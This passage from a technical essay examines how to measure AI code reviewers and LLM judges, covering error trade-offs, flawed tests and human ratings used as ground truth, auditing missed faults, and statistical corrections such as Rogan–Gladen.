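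This is the earlier rule, *F*/(*F* + *M*), with verification time added to *F* and subtracted from *M*. If a correct comment saves 10 hours, verification takes one hour and a false alarm does another hour's worth of harm, the reviewer should comment whenever it is more than 18% sure. The formula therefore favours precision only if false alarms do a lot of harm or most faults do little.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI favour precision because, they write, defences often fail by being so impractical that people choose not to use them. They accepted "modestly reduced recall" (lower sensitivity) in return for comments that developers would trust. Changing the reviewer's instructions can move it along this trade-off, from reporting only the most critical problems to reporting everything it finds. When a GPT-5 reviewer was given access to the whole project and the ability to run code, it caught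 more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. This supports the idea that missing context causes many errors on patches.

Verification can be slow even for experts. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes spending an hour on a comment that seemed wrong at first before finding that the reviewer was right.

For checks used in training, OpenAI instead tries to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if this causes more false alarms. The result by Dorner and colleagues on training against a judge's verdicts gives a reason for this. In the limit they studied, the trained generator's quality depends on the ratio *c*/(1 − *s*), so halving the rate of missed faults helps as much as doubling the rate of accepted correct code. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of correct code per try, 67% of the trained generator's answers were faulty.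 A stricter judge, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.50, has a lower J (0.30 instead of 0.38) but would leave only 62% faulty. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one judge for both purposes, partly because a generator trained to pass an over-sensitive judge may write overly cautious code.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every pull request inside the company. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of reactions to them were positive. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Those comments led to a change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written pull requests.

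### Faults that get no comment

All of OpenAI's percentages describe comments that the reviewer made, so a missed fault doesn't affect the formula's result. This is harmless when the reviewer is deciding whether to make a particular comment, because silence is then the natural zero point, but it is a problem when someone compares reviewers by the average value of their comments.

Suppose, with the costs from the example above, that one reviewer makes 10 comments, 9 of them correct, and another makes 100, 70 of them correct. The first saves an average of 7.9 hours per comment and the second 5.7, but the first saves 79 hours in total and the second 570. Net benefit avoids favoring the first reviewer for its higher average because it divides the total by the number of items reviewed, not the number of comments. Neither total measures how many faults remain. OpenAI tested the reviewer's sensitivity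 on problems that people had already found, but that test leaves out faults that nobody noticed. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests now need bug fixes later, but they give no figure.

Trębacz and colleagues also call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams may treat a review that reports no faults as a guarantee. In the talk, Trębacz said that OpenAI was already starting to see people do this.

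An AI reviewer that rarely comments is especially likely to make code review worse if people read less carefully when it is silent. Suppose human reviewers catch half of all faults when they read carefully, but only 20% of the faults the AI reviewer has missed, because they trust its silence. If the AI reviewer catches 60% of the faults, the two together catch 68%. If it catches only 30%, they catch 44%, which is worse than the humans alone. With these invented numbers, the AI reviewer must catch more than 37.5% of the faults to improve on the humans alone.

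Human scrutiny of AI-written code seems to decline with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The study is about trust in AI-written code, not in AI reviewers, but it suggests that human review is a weaker safeguard than it looks.

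### Later figures from deployed reviewers

More recent reports from developers have the same gap. Anthropic reports that after it introduced its AI reviewer, the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. It does not report how many faults the reviewer missed. The share marked incorrect is also not a false alarm rate, because engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

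*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on 341 Python projects on GitHub. Developers marked 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. Only about 7% of the more than 15,000 unresolved comments received any reply.

Even "resolved" is hard to interpret. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem are three different outcomes. Developers also sometimes accept a comment but leave the discussion unresolved, as they did in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read. In 112 they explained that the code was intentional, and in 67 they said that the comment was wrong. The three reviewers also comment on different things. About 88% of the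 resolved comments from Codex and Cursor were about functional defects, compared with 18% for Copilot, which often suggested improvements to documentation or style. Copilot's higher resolution rate may therefore reflect easier requests rather than better judgement.

### Faults of unequal severity

So far, every miss has had the same cost. Using an average cost works only if the judge is equally likely to miss cheap and expensive faults. Suppose that 45 faults are minor, each costing as much as 2 false alarms if missed, and five are severe, each costing as much as 200:

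| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor faults caught | 36 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Severe faults caught | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Sensitivity | 74% | 44% |
| Cost of misses, in false alarms | 818 | 254 |

Judge B has much lower sensitivity but prevents far more damage. A team that can sort faults by severity should therefore measure sensitivity separately for each severity class and add up the costs.

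Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, tried to measure sensitivity on severe faults. According to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), the company reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and ran Codex on them. Engineers who had handled the incidents judged that Codex's comments would have made a difference in about 22% of cases. These faults had all got past human reviewers, so they were probably harder to catch than average. But the engineers knew what had gone wrong, which makes it easier to see a vague comment as a useful warning. The replay included only harmful changes, so it could not measure false alarms.

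The best threshold also depends on where the code runs. If missing a fault would do as much harm as 200 false alarms, the judge should flag any change with more than a 0.5% chance of containing a fault. If it would do only as much harm as two, the threshold is 33%. The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. For example, Anthropic's reviewer caught a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a live service.

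OpenAI lets teams write review rules for particular parts of a project, such as a ban on renaming a message that another service depends on. In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, Srikanth (2026) reports that reviewers with such rules made 98% of the required comments in a test, compared with 58.3% without them. The test also included harmless changes, but Srikanth gives no false alarm rate for them, so a lower threshold for commenting could explain part of the gain. Much of the gain probably came from a better ability to tell faulty changes from harmless ones, because the rules contain facts that the reviewer could not get from the change. However, broad rules tended to create noise.

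### Who pays for each error

In the medical example, the same patient suffers from a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy, so it makes sense to ask what that patient prefers. In software, developers check the false alarms, but customers often suffer from the missed faults. Suppose a false alarm takes half an hour of a developer's time, while a missed fault takes two hours of the developer's time and 100 hours of customers' time. Considering only their own time, the developer would want a threshold of 20%. Counting everyone's time, it should be 0.5%. A company that tunes its reviewer to developers' reactions may therefore make it too lenient, because those reactions don't reflect the time customers lose.

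The harm from a false alarm also depends on which developer has to deal with it. Cynthia and colleagues found that when a pull request's author resolved a comment from Copilot, that author was one of the project's most experienced contributors 78% of the time. This may be because experienced contributors submit more changes, but it means that false alarms take up some of a project's scarcest time.

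Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Most of those who answered said that AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The interviews suggest that heavy workloads led people to adopt AI review, rather than the reverse. Some reviewers also complained that developers now submit code they have not read, leaving others to check it.

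### Alarms that people ignore

The expected-cost formula assumes that someone acts on every flag and that every false alarm has the same cost. If engineers act on only a share *a* of the flags, the effective sensitivity is *a* times the judge's sensitivity.

In the example of 1,000 changes, the first judge caught 160 faults. The stricter judge, with the same J, caught 180 but raised twice as many false alarms. The stricter judge prevents fewer faults than the first if engineers act on fewer than 89% of its flags but on all of the first judge's.

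The evidence that people ignore noisy tools is mostly anecdotal or comes from older kinds of software. Datadog's engineers often ignored earlier AI reviewers because their comments were too shallow or noisy. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026), a literature review of tools that scan code for security flaws, found that more than two thirds of the papers it covered named false alarms as a recurring problem. Time wasted on false alarms can reduce developers' trust in the tool.

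The survey by Newman and colleagues suggests that most developers have not given up on AI reviewers. Of those who had seen AI comments on pull requests they were reviewing, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid, 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, and only 4% said they mostly ignored them. None of this work measures how attention falls as false alarms increase, which a team would need to know to decide how much sensitivity to give up. A team could measure this by randomly varying the reviewer's strictness across projects and recording how often engineers act on correct flags.

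## What if the tests or ratings used as truth are wrong?

Errors in the tests or ratings are then counted as the judge's errors. When faults are rare, tests that fail a few correct programs can make a perfect judge appear to miss a third of the faults, while a judge that repeats the tests' mistakes appears flawless. Audits of well-known benchmarks have found many such mistakes, and tests written by AI models are often worse. In everyday use, teams tend to check only the code that the judge flags, so they don't see the faults it misses unless they also check a random sample of the code it accepted.

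### A perfect judge that appears to miss faults

In medicine, the reference standard is whatever doctors take as the truth about a patient, such as a biopsy. For code, it is usually a set of tests. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and that the tests miss 20% of the faults and fail 2% of the correct changes. A perfect judge flags the 50 faulty changes and nothing else:

| | Tests fail | Tests pass | Total |
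|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty (judge flags)** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Correct (judge accepts)** | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| **Total** | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

If the tests are trusted, 59 changes are faulty. The judge flagged 40 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 68%. It also flagged 10 of the 941 changes that passed, so its specificity appears to be 98.9%.

The correct changes that fail the tests cause nearly all of this error. They are only 2% of the correct code, but that is 19 changes, almost half as many as the real faults the tests caught. If the tests had failed no correct code, the judge's sensitivity would have been measured at 100%, even if the tests still missed a fifth of the faults.

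With a base rate of 50%, the same judge and tests give an apparent sensitivity of 98% and an apparent specificity of 83%. So when the tests are imperfect, both measured rates change with the base rate, even if the judge's behavior stays the same.

Let *u* be the share of test failures that are real faults (68% here) and *v* the share of passes that are really correct (98.9%). As long as the judge's errors are unrelated to the tests' errors, a judge with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* will appear to have:

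- apparent sensitivity = *u·s* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *c*)
- apparent specificity = *v·c* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *s*)
- apparent J = (*u* + *v* − 1) × J

In the example, *u* + *v* − 1 is 0.67, so every judge's measured Youden's index is a third lower than its true value. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would appear to have a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 89%.

Errors that the judge shares with the tests raise its measured scores instead. A judge that accepted exactly the code that passes these tests would score 100% on both measures and rank above the perfect judge, although its real sensitivity would be 80% and its real specificity 98%.

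### Mistakes in published tests

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* dropped 86 of CoderEval's 460 problems because of broken tests before using the benchmark to test judges. In 59 of these, the benchmark's own solution failed its tests. In nine, the tests passed a function with an empty body, and in another 18 they passed a function that only returned a default value such as null. These checks catch only the crudest failures, and tests that miss half of all realistic bugs would still pass them. The paper later reports a few functions that had passed the tests but were wrong, as the judge had said.

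RTLReviewBench shows how much harm a few wrong labels can do. It began with 120 pairs of hardware modules, each with a correct version and a "buggy" one. Mahmud inspected the "buggy" modules whose output had differed only slightly from the expected output, and found six that were functionally equivalent to their correct versions. They had failed because of quirks of the simulator, and some contained an instruction that delays a signal in simulation.

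Those six pairs accounted for half of all the apparent misses. The 12 reviewers missed 59 bugs in the other 114 pairs, so they must have correctly accepted the six mislabelled modules about 59 times out of 72. If Mahmud had kept these modules, wrong labels on 5% of the "buggy" ones would have doubled the average miss rate from about 4% to 8%. The distortion is greatest for strong reviewers. A reviewer that missed one bug in 114 pairs but correctly accepted all six mislabelled modules would appear to have missed seven in 120.

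The wrong labels also made most reviewers appear to have a blind spot for one code generator, missing 30% to 50% of its bugs. All of those apparent misses came from three modules with delay instructions. Nine of the 12 reviewers caught all of that generator's other bugs.

For patches to real projects, Li asked another model, GPT-5.5, to review 489 of them without seeing the test results or the judges' verdicts. It saw the problem report, the maintainers' own fix, their changes to the tests, and the patch. The sample included patches on which the tests and the three judges agreed:

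| Tests | Judges | Patches reviewed | GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Most accept | 175 | 41 (23%) |
| Pass | Most reject | 175 | 86 (49%) |
| Fail | All reject | 69 | 2 (3%) |
| Pass | All accept | 70 | 2 (3%) |

If GPT-5.5 is right, about half of the patches that passed the tests but were rejected by most judges were faulty, so many of the judges' apparent false rejections were correct. The evidence that the patches that failed the tests were correct is weaker. In 18 of the 41 disputes, GPT-5.5 flagged the tests as possibly requiring more than the problem report did. Li had told it to count a patch as correct if it fixed the reported problem and would fail only over an unstated detail, such as the exact wording of an error message, but maintainers might not count such a patch as correct.

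The last two rows guard against the common mistake of rechecking only the cases where judge and tests disagree. That kind of recheck can raise the judge's score but never lower it, because every overturned label turns one of the judge's errors into a correct verdict. The 3% rate suggests that the tests and judges share few errors, but GPT-5.5 is itself a language model and may overlook the same faults as the judges. Li also prepared the 489 patches for two human reviewers, who have not yet labelled any.

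*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training coding agents. Two models looked for individual checks that a correct fix might fail, then wrote such a fix and ran the tests on it. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), the tests rejected a fix that the researchers' procedure counted as correct. One test, for example, relied on a private method that the problem report never named.

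This doesn't mean the tests reject 55% of correct fixes, since many fixes will happen to match what the tests expect. Whether the alternative fix was reasonable is also a matter of judgement. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 suspect checks without knowing the models' verdicts, and both agreed with the models on 33 of them.

The tests in SWE-Gym accept faulty code as well. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed, 26% were wrong, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed each one with a script that exposed the broken behaviour. Another 37% were undetermined. The 26% is an escape share, so it depends on how good the code generator was, in this case a small model with 9 billion parameters.

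Li's experiment used SWE-bench Verified, whose creators had people screen the tasks for this kind of problem. OpenAI stopped evaluating its models on the benchmark on 23 February 2026. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, quotes OpenAI's reason that the benchmark "is increasingly contaminated", meaning models have seen its problems in training. Zhang and colleagues also cite an OpenAI audit of tasks that models often fail, in which most of the tasks had tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but estimated in another audit that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

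Contamination affects judges as well as code generators. A judge that has memorized the maintainers' fix may reject a patch for differing from it, and overly specific tests will often fail the same patch. The judge would then look more accurate on that benchmark than on new code.

### Tests that AI models write

Many teams that have no tests for new code ask a model to write some. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated such tests on 164 short Python problems, with 1,560 correct and 904 faulty solutions. Four Qwen2.5 models wrote tests from the problem description alone. Their tests rejected 94% to 98% of the faulty solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones.

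The best of these models wrote tests that caught 97% of the faults but also failed 58% of the correct code. If a team used those tests as the truth and 5% of the code was faulty, a perfect judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 8%.

The main cause is that the model picks a sensible input and then miscalculates the expected output. In a closer look at tests by one of the Qwen2.5 models, 115 of 164 test suites ran properly but contained at least one wrong expected output. Qwen2.5 is an old family and wrote these tests without reasoning first, but reasoning has not reliably solved the problem in newer models. It narrowed the gap between judging code and writing tests for Claude Opus but did not help GPT-5.1.

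Chen and colleagues found two remedies that need one solution known to be correct. The first is to discard any test suite that rejects that solution. This left only 20% to 39% of the suites, but those wrongly rejected at most about 5% of other correct solutions. The second is to replace each wrong expected output with whatever the known solution returns. For one model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the usable suites still caught 95% of the faulty solutions.

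Reliable tests are harder to write for large projects. SWE-Gym had already checked every task against a correct fix, yet more than half of the tasks still had tests that rejected some other correct fix. A short programming problem usually specifies the correct output, but a problem report leaves names, messages and design choices open, and the tests may depend on them.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, tried to correct this. They had a model write tests for tasks taken from real coding sessions. The tests had to reject deliberately broken versions of the original solution, each violating one requirement. A separate agent running on the same model then attempted the task from scratch, and the agent that had written the tests revised them if they seemed to have misjudged that attempt. To measure the result, another model, GPT-6 Astra,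 labelled patches as correct or faulty:

| Tests | Author of the patches | Faulty patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version by a model | GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 68% | 0.24 |
| After revision | GPT-5.6 Terra | 24% | 34% | 0.42 |
| First version by a model | GPT-5.5 | 13% | 81% | 0.07 |
| After revision | GPT-5.5 | 30% | 49% | 0.21 |
| SWE-bench Pro, official | GPT-5.6 Terra | 40% | 33% | 0.28 |
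| DeepSWE, official | GPT-5.6 Terra | 20% | 28% | 0.53 |

The first four rows cover only the 30 tasks where the revision changed the tests, so they probably describe worse tests than usual. Revision made the tests much less strict and better at separating faulty patches from correct ones.

By these figures, the official tests of SWE-bench Pro have a J of 0.28, which is within the range of 0.21 to 0.38 that Li's judges achieved on SWE-bench Verified. But Lu and colleagues graded the tests by an AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, whereas Li graded AI judges by tests. If GPT-6 Astra's mistakes are unrelated to those of the tests, the real J of the tests is higher than the table shows. When a judge and a test disagree about a patch, the best evidence comes from a third source, such as a script that makes the patch fail in a way everyone agrees is wrong.

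### Code that nobody checks

A team that uses an AI judge at work usually lacks a complete set of labels, because developers investigate only the code the judge flags and merge the rest. Medical researchers call this partial verification. It occurs, for example, in a study where only patients with a positive test get a biopsy.

Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 changes, and developers confirm that 60 of those are faulty. Every fault they know of is one that the judge caught, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. The team then picks 90 of the 900 accepted changes at random, checks them carefully and finds three faults. Each change in the sample stands for ten, which gives an estimate of 30 missed faults:

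| | Faulty | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (all checked)** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Accepted (estimated from 90 checks)** | 30 | 870 | 900 |

The estimated sensitivity is 60/90, or 67%, and the specificity is 870/910, or 96%. The specificity hardly depended on the audit, since it would still have been 96% if all 900 accepted changes had been correct.

Three faults are too few for a precise estimate. The share of accepted changes that are faulty could plausibly be from 0.7% to 9.4%, which means 6 to 85 missed faults and a sensitivity from 91% down to 41%. Even if 90 checks found no faults, the true share could still be as high as 3.3%, which means 30 missed faults and a sensitivity of 67%.

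If the judge gives a score, the team can learn more from the same effort by checking a larger share of the code that the judge nearly flagged. It might check half of the borderline changes and one in 20 of the others. Each fault found in the first group then counts as two, and each in the second as 20. The team still needs to check some of the code that looked safest, because the judge's worst misses may be there.

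Auditors can miss faults too. If they notice only half of the faults in the accepted changes, the three they found represent 60 misses instead of 30, and the sensitivity is 50%. They also should not know which changes the judge accepted, since that could make them less careful. Mixing in some flagged changes hides this from them and shows how many known faults they catch.

OpenAI measured its code reviewer's recall (sensitivity) on faults that people had already found, so the result may differ from its sensitivity to all faults. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 faults, of which people found 40. If the reviewer catches 32 of those 40 but only 20 of the other 60, its measured recall is 80% and its real sensitivity is 52%. Measured recall could also be lower than real sensitivity, if the reviewer is better at catching the faults people missed than the ones they found.

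The figures from everyday use provide even less information about misses. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change. If we assume that each of those pull requests received one comment and that every resulting change fixed a real fault, then out of 1,000 pull requests, the reviewer caught roughly 166 faulty ones and did not comment on 640. If 2% of those 640 are faulty, its sensitivity is 93%. If 10% are, it is 72%, and if 30% are, it is 46%. OpenAI could narrow this range by having engineers examine a few hundred of the pull requests that received no comment.

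### Summaries of code

Code summaries have no tests, so human ratings are the usual reference standard. The second half of *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* uses 198 of the longest functions in CoderEval. Each function had a summary by its original developer and one from each of five models. Removing the empty summaries left 1,163.

Nine people with master's degrees in computing rated the summaries, and three of them rated each summary. They gave scores from 1 to 5 for content adequacy (whether the summary covers what the code does), conciseness, and fluency and understandability. The median of the three scores served as the truth. The researchers first considered an existing dataset with ratings from 226 developers, but those developers agreed so little that the researchers collected new ratings under clearer guidelines.

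They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| Criterion | Among the raters, Java | Among the raters, Python | GPT-4-turbo and the raters' median, Java | GPT-4-turbo and the raters' median, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Conciseness | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

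On the content of Python summaries, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4-turbo, because its ratings were compared with the median of three people's ratings, which is steadier than any one person's. The smaller models did badly. GPT-3.5-turbo reached only 0.18 and 0.17 on content, and two of the CodeLlama models gave nearly every Java summary a 4 for content.

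Alpha does not show how many bad summaries a judge would let through. The researchers did not calculate sensitivity or specificity here, because a five-point scale blurs what counts as a wrong verdict. To calculate them, someone has to choose one cut-off for the human scores and another for the judge's. Here are invented scores for 200 summaries:

| Human median | Judge gives 1–2 | Judge gives 3 | Judge gives 4–5 | Total |
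|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 16 | 30 |
| 4–5 | 0 | 10 | 140 | 150 |

The same scores support four very different descriptions of the judge:

| A summary is bad if humans give | The judge flags scores of | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 2 or less | 10% | 40% | 99% |
| 2 or less | 3 or less | 10% | 80% | 87% |
| 3 or less | 2 or less | 25% | 20% | 100% |
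| 3 or less | 3 or less | 25% | 60% | 93% |

Raising the judge's cut-off makes it stricter and moves it along its ROC curve. Raising the cut-off for the human ratings changes what counts as a fault, so the judge has to detect mediocre summaries as well as poor ones. A team should first set the human cut-off based on what its readers need, then choose the judge's cut-off based on how much harm each kind of error does.

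Using the same cut-off for human and judge scores is a poor default, because judges often score more generously than people. The human raters gave CodeLlama 7B's Java summaries an average of 2.88 for content, while GPT-4-turbo gave them 3.51 and GPT-3.5-turbo gave them 4.46. If a cut-off of 3 works for the human scores, applying it to GPT-3.5-turbo's scores would accept most of the summaries that people rated below 3.

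### When the raters disagree

Rating errors distort a judge's measured sensitivity in the same way as faulty tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are bad, and each rater independently puts 15% of the summaries on the wrong side of the cut-off. The table shows how a perfect judge would appear if the majority of the raters counted as the truth:

| Raters per summary | Wrong labels | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
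|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 39% | 98% |
| 3 | 6% | 63% | 99% |
| 5 | 3% | 80% | 99.7% |

Even with five raters per summary, the perfect judge appears to miss a fifth of the bad ones. Real raters also tend to misjudge the same ambiguous summaries, so adding raters helps less than it does in the table. The problem is worst where bad summaries are rare. In the Java ratings, every source of summaries, human or model, had an average conciseness score between 4.4 and 5. Few summaries could count as bad on that criterion, so a few odd ratings could determine a judge's apparent sensitivity.

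Raters sometimes disagree without either making an error. The guidelines reserved an understandability score of 5 for summaries that need no specialist knowledge, but an expert may not notice what a newcomer would find obscure. Such summaries may have no single right label. A fairer test is to compare the judge with each pair of raters, and the third rater with the same pair. If the judge matches the pair as often as the third rater does, it is doing as well as a human rater, regardless of its apparent sensitivity.

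### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

How often raters agree gives some indication of how accurate they are. Li reports that two experts who graded the same 84 attempts by web-browsing agents agreed on 89% of them. If both are right with the same probability *a* and err independently, they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Setting this to 0.89 means each expert would be right about 94% of the time, although nobody knows which verdicts were wrong.

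Latent class methods extend this idea by treating the truth about each item as a hidden ("latent") category and estimating the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a version for several raters, with doctors assessing patients as their example. With raters who label summaries good or bad, it can start from the majority vote and then repeat two steps:

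1. Treat the current labels as the truth and calculate each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each summary is bad, by multiplying the base-rate odds by the likelihood ratio of each rater's verdict.

From the second round on, the labels are probabilities, and the process stops when the numbers barely change between rounds. Accurate raters end up with more influence than careless ones. Three raters are enough for yes-or-no labels because there are seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the base rate), and the frequencies of the eight possible combinations of verdicts provide seven independent numbers.

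*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough to estimate error rates without a trusted reference if both are applied to two populations with different base rates. Each population yields a two-by-two table with three independent numbers, so the two tables give six numbers for six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two base rates.

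For code, the two "tests" could be an AI judge and a test suite. Let both have a sensitivity of 80%, with specificities of 90% for the judge and 98% for the test suite. One set of 1,000 changes is 50% faulty and another is 10% faulty. If their errors are independent, the expected counts are:

| | Both reject | Only the judge rejects | Only the tests reject | Neither rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
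| **Set 1** | 321 | 129 | 89 | 461 |
| **Set 2** | 66 | 104 | 32 | 798 |

From these eight counts alone, the method recovers all four error rates and both base rates.

It works only if the judge and the tests err independently once the truth is fixed, so a fault that the tests miss must be no harder for the judge to catch than any other. Suppose instead that they often miss the same faults. Each still catches 80%, but now both miss 15% of the faults, whereas independent errors would make that 4%:

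| | Both reject | Only the judge rejects | Only the tests reject | Neither rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Set 1** | 376 | 74 | 34 | 516 |
| **Set 2** | 77 | 93 | 21 | 809 |

The method now estimates a sensitivity of 94% for the judge and 96% for the tests, and a base rate of 42% instead of 50% for the first set. Code with faults that both the judge and the tests miss looks exactly like correct code, so the method counts it as correct. You can't detect this mistake from the table, because six unknowns can fit six numbers perfectly.

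This makes a panel of AI judges a poor choice for latent class methods. Kohli's nine judges made so many of the same mistakes that they gave about as much information as two independent ones. Tests, human reviewers and an AI judge are a better combination, although a vague specification can mislead all of them at once. Hui and Walter's method also assumes that the error rates are the same in both populations. That is doubtful if the two sets of changes come from different code generators, because the false acceptance rates of Li's judges varied widely between agents.

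A few trusted labels can test the independence assumption if they are for changes that neither the judge nor the tests rejected. In the second example, the first set has 516 such changes. The method implies that only about one of them is faulty, but 75 are. A team that carefully checked 50 of them would expect to find about seven faults.

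## Can a judge's known error rates correct the score it gives?

A team that knows how often its judge accepts faulty code and rejects correct code can correct the average score to estimate what share of the code is correct, but it can't tell which of the accepted programs are faulty. The classic correction divides by Youden's index, J, so its estimates are very uncertain when the judge is weak. For judges of GitHub patches, whose J is 0.2 to 0.4, a team would learn more by ignoring the judge and averaging a few hundred trusted labels. A newer method, prediction-powered inference, gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels, but the labels have to come from a random sample of the code being scored.

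### Why the raw score is biased

Let *T* be the true share of correct code and *A* the share that the judge accepts, which people often report as the score. With *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity, the judge accepts a share *c* of the correct code and a share 1 − *s* of the faulty code. By the law of total probability:

- *A* = *cT* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *T*)

Take again the judge from Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 (their *q*₀ and *q*₁). If half of the code is correct, the judge accepts 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% of it. Other true scores give:

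| Truly correct | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 84% | 90% |

The judge's raw score is too high for generators whose code is correct less than 75% of the time and too low for those above 75%. It is right only at 75%, where the wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out.

The formula can also be written as *A* = (1 − *s*) + *J·T*, a straight line with slope *J*. The measured difference between two generators is therefore the real difference multiplied by *J*. For this judge, a 10-point improvement appears as 6 points. For GPT-6 Sol on GitHub patches, with a *J* of 0.38, it would appear as less than 4.

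The choice of judge can affect the score more than the quality of the code does. If 60% of a set of patches were correct, GPT-6 Sol would accept 63% of the set and Gemini 3.5 Flash would accept 81%, based on their median error rates.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for *T* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from the results of a screening test:

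- *T* = (*A* + *s* − 1)/(*s* + *c* − 1)

The numerator is the accepted share minus 1 − *s*, the share the judge would accept if all the code were faulty. Dividing by J then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. For the judge that accepts 84%, this gives (0.84 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.90, which is the true score.

The correction changes the overall score but not the verdict on any program. Suppose the judge accepts 600 of 1,000 programs, and the corrected score is 50%. The error rates then imply that about 150 of the 600 accepted programs are faulty and about 50 of the 400 rejected ones are correct. The calculation doesn't identify which ones, so a team that merges all 600 still merges the 150 faulty ones. The correction is useful for a benchmark score or for tracking quality over time, but not for reviewing a particular change.

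Correcting the scores also cannot change the order of a leaderboard if the same error rates are used for every generator, because the corrected score rises linearly with the raw one. It only widens the gaps between generators.

Some corrected scores are impossible. If the judge in the example accepted 27% of a set of programs, the formula would give −5%. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, which estimates how many people have antibodies to a disease, replaces negative estimates with zero. A slightly negative score may be due to chance, but a very negative one suggests that the error rates are wrong for these programs. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the correction requires unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy for the particular application.

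### How precise is the corrected score?

In practice, a team has to estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, in which each item has both a verdict and a trusted label. (Errors in those labels carry over into the corrected score.) Lee and colleagues combine the correction with a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Let *n* be the number of programs being scored, *m*_f the number of faulty programs in the calibration set and *m*_c the number of correct ones. Three terms add up to the uncertainty:

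- the limited number of programs scored: *A*(1 − *A*)/*n*
- the uncertain sensitivity: (1 − *T*)² · *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*_f
- the uncertain specificity: *T*² · *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*_c

The variance of the corrected score is their sum divided by J².

Suppose the judge accepts 600 of 1,000 programs, and its error rates are estimated from 100 faulty and 100 correct programs. The three terms contribute 24%, 53% and 23% of the variance, and the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. Judging an unlimited number of programs would reduce the margin only to 9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

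Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly to make the interval more reliable for small samples. They add one right and one wrong verdict to each half of the calibration set, and about two acceptances and two rejections to the programs being scored. In this example, their interval runs from 39% to 60%. An ordinary interval around the raw score would be much narrower, from 57% to 63%, but would exclude the true value of 50%.

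Simulations of the method used this judge, 1,000 scored items and 200 calibration items, with 10,000 runs at each of 21 true scores from 0% to 100%. The method's interval contained the true score about 95% of the time, whatever that score was. The interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few true scores.

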